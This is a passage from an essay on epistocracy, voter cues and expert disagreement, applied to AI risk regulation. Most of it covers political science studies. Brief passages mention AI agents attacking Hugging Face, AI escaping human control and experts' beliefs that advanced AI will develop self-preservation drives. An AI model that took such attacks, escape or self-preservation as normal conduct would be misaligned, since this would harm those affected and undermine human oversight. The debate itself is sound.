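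A bigger problem is who writes the questions. States in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned them. *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture* describes the common worry that incumbents would give more power to their own supporters rather than to the knowledgeable. Brennan concedes that an exam would invite such abuse, but he hopes citizens would watch it closely because attempts to take away votes make them so angry. He also thinks the countries that most need an exam might run it worst, and he would trust Denmark with one more than he would trust Italy.

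Questions about AI would be particularly hard to mark. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but an examiner who followed the experts in the 2022 tournament might have marked down a voter who expected it to do so that soon.

### A lottery for the right to vote

A government could train a random sample of people instead of searching for those who are already competent. López-Guerra (2021), in *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery*, proposes drawing a new sample before each election and letting only its members vote. They would first study the options, perhaps by questioning experts and discussing the candidates in small groups. The sample would start out with the same mix of people as the whole electorate, so the demographic objection would be much weaker.

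Brennan doubts that a few days of discussion could teach voters enough, since most undergraduates don't understand basic microeconomics after a semester. López-Guerra calls this reasoning the "expertise fallacy", because a parent can decide competently about a child's brain surgery by consulting several neurologists, without becoming one. Similarly, fifty randomly chosen economics professors could score each candidate's economic claims, and voters could learn the scores. When Republicans proposed tax cuts in 2017, voters could have learned in seconds that only 2% of a panel of economists agreed the cuts would promote growth.

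This would suit AI questions on which specialists largely agree, such as whether computing power alone shows that a system is too dangerous. It would help less with estimating the chance of catastrophe, on which the two sides remained far apart after eight weeks of debate in 2023. Voters would mostly learn from the scores that the experts disagreed.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin objects that whoever designs the training could skew it. López-Guerra accepts this but replies that an exam would be just as easy to bias. He also denies that the lottery would create a ruling class. If a country chose people at random to live as billionaires for 24 hours, he argues, they would not really become everyone else's superiors, because anybody might be chosen next time. This is a fair reply about status, but the people chosen to vote would affect everyone else's lives for years.

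### Government by simulated oracle

Under another of Brennan's proposals, everyone votes, gives some demographic information and takes a short quiz. Officials then use this information to estimate the country's enlightened preferences, and that estimate decides the election.

Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, works out a version using a survey of 2,194 people in Britain, conducted the year after the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Reported support for remaining was 49.4%, and the model raised it to 54.5%. A model that left out party identity and union membership gave 55.7%, while one that added a measure of authoritarianism gave 51.9%. All three produced a majority for remaining, but they differed by almost four points, so the choice of model could decide a closer vote. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging several reasonable models. Somebody would still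 have to decide which models were reasonable and persuade the losing side that a calculation should override the ballots.

The correction would often not change who won. In Larry Bartels's simulations, fully informed American voters would have chosen the same president every time. Similar studies found that the winner would probably have changed in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones. Ahlstrom-Vij expects larger effects in the long run, because parties would start to compete for informed preferences instead of actual ones. For AI policy, the quiz would need questions about AI, since people who do well on general political questions often lack the relevant facts.

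### An expert veto

The mildest proposal leaves ordinary voting unchanged. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Brennan describes an *epistocratic veto*. An elected legislature would make laws as it does now, but a council of people who had passed a demanding exam could block them. The council could not make laws itself.

Blocking a law is not always the cautious choice, though. If the council vetoed a licensing law, companies could keep training larger models without a licence. In the United States, which still has no federal law on frontier AI, a veto would mostly protect those who benefit from having no rules.

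Most critics have asked whether the people with extra power would be wise or legitimate, but Goldstein, in *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem*, examines how the veto would change behaviour elsewhere in the political system. Legislators who expected a veto might write a weaker bill, or pass a popular but reckless one and rely on the council to stop it. A defender can answer that constitutional courts already block laws in many democracies, and that a large majority of legislators could be allowed to override the council. But the easier the override, the less the veto would protect against the voters Brennan worries about.

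### Landemore's case for including everyone

The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks that epistocrats have the remedy backwards. Hard problems call for many ways of thinking, and nobody knows in advance which will be useful. The cheapest way to get them all is therefore to include everyone. Landemore draws on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page about people who take turns improving a solution until nobody can improve it further. They assume that:

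- everyone agrees which of two solutions is better, and nobody ever makes a solution worse;
- no individual always reaches the best solution;
- whenever a solution is not the best, somebody in the population can improve it;
- one kind of problem-solver does best on average.

Under these conditions, a large enough group drawn at random from a large enough population will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the population's best individuals. In a large population, the best individuals all think the same way, so they get stuck in the same place.

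Suppose four solutions are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Experts can get from 1 or 2 to 3, but no further. Amateurs can't improve on 1 or 2, but they can get from 3 to 4. An expert working alone scores an average of 3.25 across the four starting points, and an amateur scores 2.75. A group of experts that starts at 1 will stop at 3, while a mixed group will reach 4.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that results like this one depend largely on ability, and that all the theorems in Landemore's political argument presuppose some ability and knowledge. In the example, the amateurs help only because they know the last step. If they couldn't improve any solution, the mixed group would also stop at 3. Adding a different kind of expert who knew the last step would help the experts just as much, since they lose only because they are identical.

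AI policy also fails the first condition, because people can't agree whether a cap on computing power is better than a testing rule. Even where the theorem applies, it is about solving problems together rather than voting. As Estlund points out, a system could let everyone join the discussion but only the wisest vote. Landemore's argument therefore supports consulting a wide range of people about AI more than it supports giving each of them an equal vote.

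### Votes as protection, and Somin's alternative

A better argument for equal votes is that they protect people. In *Epistocracy and Public Interests*, Malcolm argues that governments must take account of the interests of everyone who can vote, or risk losing power. He calls this the Interests Argument, and acknowledges that governments don't respond fully to voters' interests.

Brennan (in Zeringue 2016) replies that one person's vote protects them from domination no better than a lottery ticket protects them from poverty. That is true of a single vote, but a voter exam would remove many votes at once, often from people in similar circumstances. If it excluded most call-centre workers, politicians would have much less reason to care what AI did to their jobs.

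Somin agrees with the epistocrats that voters are badly informed, but distrusts any scheme that incumbents would have to approve. In *Democracy and Political Ignorance*, he recommends a smaller and more decentralised government. Voters would have fewer issues to follow, and people could choose between policies by moving, which he calls *foot voting*. A family deciding between two towns will get the one it chooses, so it has good reason to learn about their schools and taxes.

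Foot voting could work for some uses of AI, such as whether the local police may use face recognition. It can't protect anyone from a system that has escaped human control, because the danger would reach them wherever they moved. Shrinking government would leave decisions about such systems to a few companies rather than to individuals, and people who refused to buy those companies' products would still face the risk.

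### Using experts without unequal votes

Most epistocratic proposals work best if knowledgeable people are spread across society and have a normal range of interests. But knowledge of frontier AI is concentrated in the companies that a government would want to regulate. A council chosen for its technical knowledge would probably include many people whose salaries or shares depended on its decisions. Choosing only outsiders would reduce this conflict of interest, but it would also exclude some of the people who know most.

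Citizens would also have to know which experts to obey. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's instructions are useful only if following them is easier than judging the matter oneself. When citizens have good reason to trust different experts, or none, no expert has authority over all of them. People are in roughly this position when they must choose between AI researchers who expect a catastrophe and forecasters who don't.

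Democracies can already use experts while everyone keeps an equal vote. Voters elect legislators, who set an agency's aims and delegate technical decisions to it. If the agency does badly, legislators can change its powers or leaders. Central banks work broadly like this, and the economist Garett Jones argues that independent ones achieve lower inflation than those under closer political control. Landa and Pevnick (2019) treat representative democracy itself as a defensible kind of epistocracy. Estlund is not sure he would object to the extra power of legislators, judges and appointed officials, although it is formally unequal.

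The federal body in the draft SAFE AI Act, which could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, would fit this model. It would give epistocrats much of what they want from an exam or a veto without taking away anyone's vote. But it would be harder to supervise than a central bank, which can be judged on monthly inflation figures. An agency that prevents rare catastrophes may look much the same as one that has been lucky. Companies could also capture it by offering its staff better-paid jobs, the danger Karpf saw for evaluators at Anthropic.

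### Existential risk and the case for democracy

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, argue that existential risks, among which they count permanent worldwide oppression as well as extinction, weaken the case for treating democracy as a requirement of justice. They start from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society or which generation they belonged to. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political rights. Porter and Gibbons disagree:

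1. People who might belong to any generation would want earlier generations to have kept existential risk low.
2. Voters are often ignorant and irrational, and elections reward politicians for short-term benefits, so democracy may not always keep the risk as low as possible.
3. Nobody knows which system would do best.
4. People choosing principles of justice therefore have a reason to allow experiments with some non-democratic systems, as long as these protect other basic liberties.

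Porter and Gibbons compare democracy to a racehorse with three legs in casts. The other horses might be in worse shape, but a gambler who hasn't seen them has little reason to back this one in every race. Porter and Gibbons stress that their argument gives a reason to reject the requirement, but that other considerations, such as citizens' self-respect, might outweigh that reason. They accept that today's democracies outperform today's authoritarian governments, and don't claim to know that epistocracy would do better.

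The second step is easy to accept because it is a weak claim. Probably no system always keeps every existential risk as low as possible, so the same doubt applies to whatever might replace democracy. Trying out alternatives is also a slow way to learn about AI. Porter and Gibbons concede that nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out which government handles it best, so an experiment could only measure something indirect, such as how well officials plan ahead. That might take decades, while Amodei feared that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. Porter and Gibbons use AI as an example of a risk that is hard to understand, but they count it among the disputed cases and base their argument on less controversial dangers, such as nuclear war.

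Members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have debated a more practical version of the question online. One contributor warned that the movement was pushing for technocracy, or decisions based on expert opinion, without having examined the alternative of following public opinion. The contributor thought that great uncertainty is a reason to follow the public, while a wide gap between the best and worst policies is a reason to follow experts. Existential risk involves both, so the contributor suggested that experts might try to persuade the public instead of lobbying politicians. If they succeeded, following the public and following experts would lead to similar policies.

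Someone with years of experience around the US government replied that politicians already hear from many experts, so a new expert mostly takes influence from other experts rather than from the public. The first contributor found this convincing and no longer thought the choice so important for the movement. Another participant doubted that the public has a definite opinion on most issues, since rewording a poll question can reverse the result. These were impressions rather than research findings. But if the reply is right, giving AI safety researchers more access to Congress may reduce the influence of company lobbyists more than that of voters.

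### Whether epistocracy counts against a slowdown

Epistocrats can want more time even if they don't expect better public opinion to improve decisions. Researchers could use the time to test existing models, and officials could hire specialists and write rules. Epistocratic institutions would also take time to set up. A government could hardly design a voter exam, defend it in court and hold an election under it during a one-year pause.

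Epistocrats might want a slowdown of a different length, one that ended when the experts had learned enough, even if the public had learned nothing. They might also worry that a two-year slowdown starting in December 2026 would include the federal elections of November 2028, when badly informed voters could push Congress into a harmful policy. An epistocrat who feared this might prefer a shorter slowdown, or one that an independent agency controlled.

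A stronger case against slowing down would be that experts already know enough to proceed safely, or that they can learn what they need only from more capable models. Their record of underestimating AI progress makes the first claim hard to believe. The second may be true of some dangers, but researchers can still learn a good deal from the models they have.

It is also unclear whether giving the knowledgeable more power would speed up AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts thought a major AI-driven disaster was much more likely than the public did, although they were also more hopeful about AI's overall effect on the country. Many employees of frontier companies signed the July statement about having the option to buy time. They chose to sign, so they may not be typical of their colleagues, but a test of technical knowledge would favour them.

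## Testing whether cues can replace knowledge

Many political scientists think most voters can adopt the conclusions of someone who knows more, as Brennan's Sally does when she votes as her sister advises. If they are right, the public needs neither an exam nor a long course of study. A slowdown would then help voters mainly by giving knowledgeable people time to reach conclusions worth adopting.

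A cue is informative only if it varies with the facts. Suppose a nurses' union opposes 90% of the hospital bills that would harm patients and 10% of those that would help them. If a patient thinks a new bill is equally likely to harm or help, learning that the union opposes it should raise their estimate that it is harmful from 50% to 90%. If the union opposes 90% of both kinds of bill, the patient learns nothing from its opposition. So the patient doesn't have to read the bill, but does need some idea of how often the union opposes harmful bills and how often it opposes helpful ones.

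Samuel Popkin made the best-known case for voters like this in *The Reasoning Voter* (1991). While campaigning in Texas in 1976, President Gerald Ford bit into a tamale without removing the husk. Popkin thought Mexican-American voters could reasonably infer from this that Ford knew little about them. In an interview quoted in Big Think's *The WPost on Science, Politics, and the Miserly Public*, Popkin says that voters "process a lot more than they can recall in interviews", so a quiz makes them look less informed than they are. But he also warned that a little personal information about a candidate can crowd out a lot of political information, and a candidate who makes Ford's mistake may still have the better policies. To find out whether cues lead people to the right vote, researchers need something to compare the vote with.

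### California's five insurance measures

In November 1988 Californians voted on five competing measures about car insurance. Premiums were high and rising fast, and the legislature was deadlocked. The campaigns spent more than $80 million. Neither major party had its own measure, so voters couldn't simply follow their party. *The Times Poll*, from the Los Angeles Times, listed the sponsors. Trial lawyers backed one measure and the insurance industry backed two. Harry Miller, a dissident insurance executive, sponsored another with a state assemblyman, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader backed Proposition 103.

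Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used an exit poll to study how 339 voters in Los Angeles County had voted. The poll asked them which propositions would introduce each of four policies, such as discounts for good drivers, and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each proposition. Lupia could then compare voters who knew little about the measures with well-informed voters who also knew where the industry stood. The table gives the difference in how the two groups voted, in percentage points.

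| Proposition | Sponsor | A main provision | Knew little, but knew the industry's position | Knew little, and didn't know its position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | Discounts for good drivers | 0.5 | 27.8 |
| 101 | Harry Miller and an assemblyman | Lower rates, with limits on claims | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 103 | Ralph Nader | Lower rates, and no pricing by neighbourhood | 0.6 | 49.4 |
| 104 | Insurance industry | No-fault insurance | 0.0 | 17.8 |
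| 106 | Insurance industry | Limits on lawyers' fees | 2.0 | 34.8 |

Knowing one fact about the industry was enough to close a 49-point gap on Nader's measure, Proposition 103. A driver who wanted cheaper insurance and knew that insurers were fighting the measure could guess that it would cost insurers money and save drivers some. Proposition 103 passed narrowly, and voters rejected the other four measures.

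The match is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, everyone in the comparison group also knew the industry's position, so the two groups may have voted alike because both followed that cue. Well-informed voters who did not know the industry's position differed from the comparison group by 6 to 26 points. Second, if the industry's position had been a bad guide, it would have misled both groups that followed it, and the table would look the same.

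The quiz also gave points for leaving wrong answers blank, so someone who ticked one box at random for each question had a better than even chance of counting as well informed. A 2019 reanalysis rescored the answers, adding a point for each correct tick and subtracting one for each wrong tick. Under this scoring, poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position differed from the comparison group by 3 to 8 points, and those who didn't know it differed by 11 to 36. The cue still helped a great deal, but it no longer made up for all the missing knowledge.

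Los Angeles was also a favourable place to test cues. On election night, the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103* reported that the insurance industry's $60 million campaign had convinced many voters outside the Los Angeles and Orange County area that Nader's measure might raise their premiums. Those voters could have known that the industry opposed the measure and still believed its advertisements.

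A later California vote raises doubts about using well-informed voters as the standard. In 2008 the state voted on Proposition 7, a renewable energy measure. People who knew basic facts about it were no better than others at voting in line with their own stated views on the policy. A cue that made everyone vote like the well informed would have achieved little in that vote.

### A checklist for believing a speaker

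Lupia and the political scientist Mathew McCubbins then asked when a listener can learn from someone else's advice. In their model, which Lupia (2004) sets out in slides on their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*, a speaker tells a listener which of two options is better for the listener. The speaker can lie, and the listener isn't sure whether the speaker knows the answer or wants the same outcome.

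A simplified version shows why both matter. Let k be the chance that the speaker knows the answer and c the chance that the speaker shares the listener's interests. A knowledgeable speaker tells the truth if their interests agree and lies if they conflict, while an ignorant one is right half the time. Then:

chance that the advice is right = ½ + k(c − ½)

If k is 0.9 and c is 0.8, the advice is right 77% of the time. If c falls to 0.5, the advice is no better than a coin toss, however much the speaker knows. If c falls to 0.3 and k stays at 0.9, the advice is right only 32% of the time, so an expert with the wrong motives is worse than no adviser. If k is zero, good intentions don't make the advice more accurate.

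Listeners often know nothing about a speaker's motives, but outside conditions can sometimes make up for that. Suppose the speaker in the 32% case faces a 60% chance that a checker will replace a false statement with the true one before the listener acts. The listener then ends up with the right answer about 73% of the time. The whole argument reduces to a checklist:

- *Knowledge.* Does the speaker know which option is better for me?
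- *Shared interests.* Does the speaker want the outcome that I would want?
- *Penalties for lying.* If not, would a lie cost the speaker more than it could gain them?
- *Checking.* Is somebody likely to test the statement and tell me if it is false?
- *Costly effort.* Did the speaker pay a price that only someone with a lot at stake would pay?

Listeners have reason to believe a speaker they judge to be knowledgeable and to share their interests. When shared interests are missing or unclear, strong enough penalties or checks can take their place. *The Democratic Dilemma* gives the example of jurors, who believe witnesses they have never met because the witnesses face cross-examination and can be prosecuted for perjury. Penalties deter lying but don't prevent honest mistakes, so they are little use if the witness doesn't know the answer.

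Costly effort is harder to interpret, because it shows how much the speaker cares but not which side the listener should take. Californians could tell from the insurers' $60 million that Proposition 103 mattered a lot to insurers, but they still had to know that what was bad for insurers was probably good for drivers. The insurers understood this and channelled some of their money through organisations that looked like consumer groups.

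All five questions share a problem. Persuasion depends on what people believe about the speaker, but they learn something only if those beliefs are true. For example, a swindler's victim would answer yes to the first two questions.

Lupia and McCubbins tested the model in a laboratory. Participants earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly, and an adviser told them "heads" or "tails" before they predicted. Hidden die rolls determined whether the adviser knew the result and whether the adviser earned money from the participant's correct predictions or incorrect ones. Participants mostly took the advice, and predicted well, in the conditions where the model predicted they would. In a telephone survey of 1,464 people, some heard that the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh or the liberal television host Phil Donahue supported or opposed spending more on prisons. The host's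 opinion most influenced people who thought he knew about prisons and usually shared their views. Once Lupia and McCubbins accounted for those two perceptions, sharing the host's ideology mattered much less.

A coin toss is an easy test because it has a right answer that the adviser can see. Lupia and McCubbins say in a university announcement carried by Newswise (1998) that a reasoned choice requires "the ability to predict the consequences of actions", not full information. Jeffrey Friedman would reply that in politics the adviser often can't predict them either. That would make k close to zero in the formula, and greater honesty would then not improve the advice.

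### Who gains from shortcuts

Lupia compared voters who already differed in what they knew, while Lau and Redlawsk (2001), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, watched people gather information. In four experiments, 657 American adults took part in mock presidential campaigns with invented candidates. Headings such as "Walker's stand on defense spending" scrolled down a screen, and participants clicked on the ones they wanted to read. The headings kept moving while they read, and 20-second advertisements sometimes filled the screen, so nobody could read everything.

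Lau and Redlawsk recorded how early and how often each person looked at five kinds of cue: the candidates' party, ideology, endorsements, poll results and appearance. Almost everyone used each cue. They counted a vote as correct if it went to the candidate who best fitted the voter's own views on the matters that voter had treated as important. This avoids having experts decide which candidate was best.

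Heavy reliance on party, ideology and endorsements raised the chance of a correct vote by 20% among people who knew and followed politics well, but lowered it by almost 21% among people who didn't. An informed person can infer a lot about what a candidate will probably do from the word "Republican" or the name of an interest group, while an uninformed person can infer much less.

Relying on party labels served even informed people badly when a candidate was untypical of the party. In one experiment, some participants faced an opponent from the other party who held a mixture of very liberal, very conservative and moderate positions. Among informed people facing this opponent, those who relied heavily on party labels voted correctly 58% of the time, against 77% for those who relied on them less. When the opponent was typical of the party, the figures were 81% and 55%.

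Participants were also poor at noticing when they needed help. They used endorsements and polls less in a four-candidate primary than in a two-candidate one, even though the larger field gave them more to read.

The participants were volunteers who had about half an hour, no previous knowledge of the candidates and nobody to talk to. They also chose how much to rely on cues. Some uninformed people may have clicked on party labels because they were already confused, in which case the labels didn't cause their mistakes. Real elections give people more time, and Lau and Redlawsk had earlier estimated that about three-quarters of voters in recent presidential elections voted correctly by a similar standard.

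Two later studies help explain the mixed results. In *Closing the Gap* (2009), Cheryl Boudreau had people solve maths problems with help from a speaker who knew the answers. When the speaker had good reason to tell the truth, people who were weak at maths improved enough to nearly catch up with those who were strong. A trustworthy speaker who gives the answer outright can therefore help people who know little. In *Heuristics Behaving Badly* (2013), Logan Dancey and Geoffrey Sheagley asked Americans how their senators had voted. When a senator had broken with the party, the people most interested in politics were the most likely to get it wrong, because they knew the party's position and assumed the senator had followed it. This resembles the result for the untypical candidate, but with real politicians.

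### The knowledge needed to choose a cue

Kuklinski and Quirk (2000), in *Reconsidering the Rational Public*, argue that political scientists borrowed the reassuring idea of mental shortcuts from psychology but left out the drawbacks. Psychologists had studied these shortcuts largely because they lead to predictable errors. People fall back on stereotypes and first impressions without noticing, rather than choosing a shortcut to suit the task, and they often feel most certain when they are wrong.

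Ilya Somin objects, in *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* (2004) and later work, that shortcuts usually depend on the kind of knowledge they are supposed to replace. To use a party label, voters have to know what the party stands for. To judge a government by results, they have to know what happened and whether the government caused it. To follow an expert, they have to know which experts are worth following, and they may prefer someone entertaining who tells them what they already think. Somin adds that they have little reason to choose carefully, since choosing a bad adviser does a voter no more harm than casting a bad vote.

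Lupia reasonably replies that legislators work the same way. They face hundreds or thousands of bills, leave most of the fact-finding to committees and officials, and use shortcuts to decide how to vote on most bills. If using shortcuts disqualified voters, it would disqualify Congress too. But a senator has staff who can check an adviser's record, and loses something if the adviser is wrong.

Using a cue also takes less knowledge than Somin's argument can suggest. Californians in 1988 had to know that insurers wanted to keep premiums up. Most adults know that without studying politics, because they buy insurance. The objection is much stronger when the speaker's interests are unfamiliar to voters.

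### Following a party

People use their party as a cue more than any other. This is reasonable if they chose the party because it shares their values and employs people who study the details. But they may instead have taken their values from the party, in which case they can't use its endorsement to judge whether a policy serves aims of their own.

In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people to try to separate voters who choose a candidate for his policies from voters who adopt the policies of a candidate they already support. During the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. If voters had been choosing by policy, those who learned the candidates' positions should have moved towards the one they agreed with. Lenz found that they mostly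 kept their candidate and changed their opinion of the policy. He found the same pattern in other cases, often among people who didn't know whether the politician they were following was liberal or conservative.

*Democracy for Realists* (2016), by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, argues that party loyalty comes mainly from social identity and also affects beliefs about facts. By 1996 the US budget deficit had fallen sharply under President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, yet most Republicans thought it had grown.

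Donald Trump had at times supported both liberal and conservative versions of the same policies, which gave Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope an unusually clean way to test whether cues can replace knowledge. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), they told some Republicans that Trump backed the liberal version and others that he backed the conservative one. Both groups moved toward the position they were told he held. The people who moved most included strong Republicans and those who knew least about politics. Because the cue could move similar people in either direction, it was not helping them find the policy that fit their values.

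Other experiments suggest that people follow parties partly because they have little other information. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock gave people a description of a policy along with the parties' positions on it. The description affected their opinions at least as much as the parties' positions did. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) tested arguments on 24 policy issues and found that an argument persuaded people about as well when their party's leader took the opposite side. Both results are encouraging for anyone who wants the public to learn, but the researchers gave people the information, whereas most voters would have to find it themselves.

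The order of events therefore matters for AI. Good explanations may shape people's opinions if they come before the parties take sides. If they come later, many people will already have adopted a position, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment suggests that these people will argue with a source they associate with the other party.

### Where cues have matched informed choice

Four features of California's insurance vote made a cue unusually helpful. The evidence on parties and mock elections shows what happens when some of those features are missing.

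One was a *clear interest group*. Voters knew who the insurers were and why they might oppose lower premiums. After the vote, the Los Angeles Times' *Head-On Voter Collision Totals Special Interests* noted that Nader's measure was the one people least associated with narrow special interests. The companies that build frontier AI are also an obvious interest group, but their position is harder to interpret. Some chief executives want a slower pace and others don't, and a company might ask for regulation because it fears a catastrophe or because the rules would hurt its rivals more.

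Voters also had a *known stake*. Drivers knew roughly what they paid for insurance and that they wanted to pay less. With a novel technical risk, people don't know how likely they are to be harmed, or how much they would lose in medical treatments or wages if the technology were delayed. Without knowing what they stand to gain or lose, they will struggle to tell who shares their interests.

Each proposition was a *simple choice* between yes and no. This is the easiest condition to meet for AI, since a legislature could vote on a licensing rule on its own. In survey experiments published in 2001, people considered trade-offs between policies once they were told which options were feasible, and neither education nor political sophistication made much difference. But a real AI bill would probably combine licensing with liability, export controls and preemption of state laws, and voters would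 learn little about any one part from an endorsement of the whole bill.

The last condition is *feedback*. Drivers get a bill every year, so they can find out whether the people they trusted were right. Achen and Bartels doubt that voters use feedback well even when they have it. They argue that voters punish presidents for droughts and floods, and that Woodrow Wilson lost votes in New Jersey in 1916 because of shark attacks. In 2018, Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall looked at many more shark attacks and found little evidence that they affect elections. Somin, who distrusts most shortcuts, has long accepted that voters will punish leaders for very large and obvious harms, citing Amartya Sen's finding that democracies almost never have famines.

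AI has never caused a catastrophe, so voters can't judge an adviser on that risk by the record so far. They could still judge the adviser on smaller claims that somebody can check within months, such as what the next model will be able to do or whether a company will keep a promise about testing. A one-year slowdown would give voters some such results to consider, if advisers made their claims publicly and early enough.

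## Following cues when experts disagree about AI risk

A voter who wants an adviser on AI risk will find many qualified people who contradict each other. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the methods behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio think AI could endanger civilisation, while LeCun thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero. Another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, puts that chance at 99%. Telling this voter to follow the experts doesn't help unless the voter has some way to choose between them.

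### How AI experts divide

Severin Field collected those estimates in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and surveyed 111 AI experts to learn the reasons for them. The experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Experts who see AI as a *controllable tool* tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Experts who see AI as an *uncontrollable agent* expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The table gives average agreement with four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

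| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Across the whole sample, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both, taking the danger seriously while thinking it exaggerated.

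Many of the experts didn't know the main arguments for worrying. One is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way. A system designed to cure a disease and one designed to win at chess would both do better with more computing power, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. Field reports in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of it. The detailed results imply a higher figure, since 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, leaving 37% who knew at least a little.

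The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this. Learning the arguments may have worried people, or people who were already worried may have looked for them. The safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning. Only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, so the percentages are rough.

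A 2023 survey reached 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Eight weeks of debate in 2023 did not resolve the disagreement between forecasters on the two sides, so voters can't expect it to disappear during a slowdown.

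A voter could adopt the median expert estimate. Even 5% is well above the 1% risk that half the Australians in Noetel's survey would not accept in exchange for large benefits. But if one side has better evidence, the median gives too much weight to the other.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts without becoming one. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he described five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

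1. *Arguments.* A novice can't check technical premises, but may notice that one expert answers objections while the other ignores them. The more fluent expert may only be the better debater, though.
2. *Numbers agreeing.* Support from other experts counts only if they reached their views at least partly independently. A guru's disciples add nothing if they would have believed whatever the guru told them.
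3. *Credentials.* Degrees, posts and prizes record what other experts thought of someone's competence.
4. *Interests and biases.* An expert who gains from one answer may give it even if it is false.
5. *Track record.* Some claims that only experts can make become easy for anyone to check later. A novice can't calculate the date of an eclipse but can look up on the day.

Goldman thought that experts' track records might be the novice's best evidence. Those records are hard to use when experts are predicting something that has never happened.

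Elizabeth Anderson, also a philosopher, proposed simpler tests in a 2011 article about climate change. She wanted people to ask whether a speaker has relevant expertise, has a history of dishonesty or a conflict of interest, and behaves responsibly towards critics. Someone who avoids peer review or keeps repeating a refuted claim fails the last test. She then wanted people to find out whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson argued that anyone with a secondary education and access to the web could do this.

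Her tests work well for climate change because nearly all climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet. For AI, the tests rule out cranks but leave many honest experts on each side. Experts do largely agree that the danger deserves attention, so a voter can trust them on that point and treat any single estimate of its size with caution.

### How visible dissent misleads people

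People often misjudge how far experts agree, even when they have the numbers. In experiments that the psychologist Derek Koehler published in 2016, participants saw how many members of an expert panel took each side of various questions. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less, and they were worse at telling which questions had a strong consensus.

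News coverage can have a similar effect. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) gave students articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Those who read a "balanced" article were less sure that the claim was false and more likely to think experts were divided. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found that telling Americans about even a small minority of dissenting scientists reduced their support for an environmental policy.

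In these cases, balance made experts look more divided than they were. Experts are divided on AI risk, but a debate can still misrepresent how their views are spread. If a television programme paired LeCun with Yampolskiy, viewers would hear estimates near 0% and 99% but none near the median of 5%. A newspaper could also mislead readers by accurately reporting only one result from Field's survey, either that 78% of experts want researchers to be concerned about catastrophe or that 43% think the risk is overstated.

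### Applying the tests to September 2026

In one week of September 2026, several kinds of adviser gave the public conflicting cues about AI risk. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Four days later Amodei published his essay, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed a slower pace. On the 14th President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown.

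The clearest exchange of *arguments* was about incentives, which people can follow without knowing machine learning. Zuckerberg argued that every lab already has reason to train its models safely because it would face "significant liability" for harm, as ABC News reported. But Coxon had already said that researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The incentives Zuckerberg described were also in place in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Zuckerberg could reply that OpenAI then paused some of its evaluations to add safeguards, as AP reported, without needing an industry-wide agreement. Coxon's side has the stronger argument here, because liability for a harm does little to deter a company that thinks a rival will cause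 the same harm anyway.

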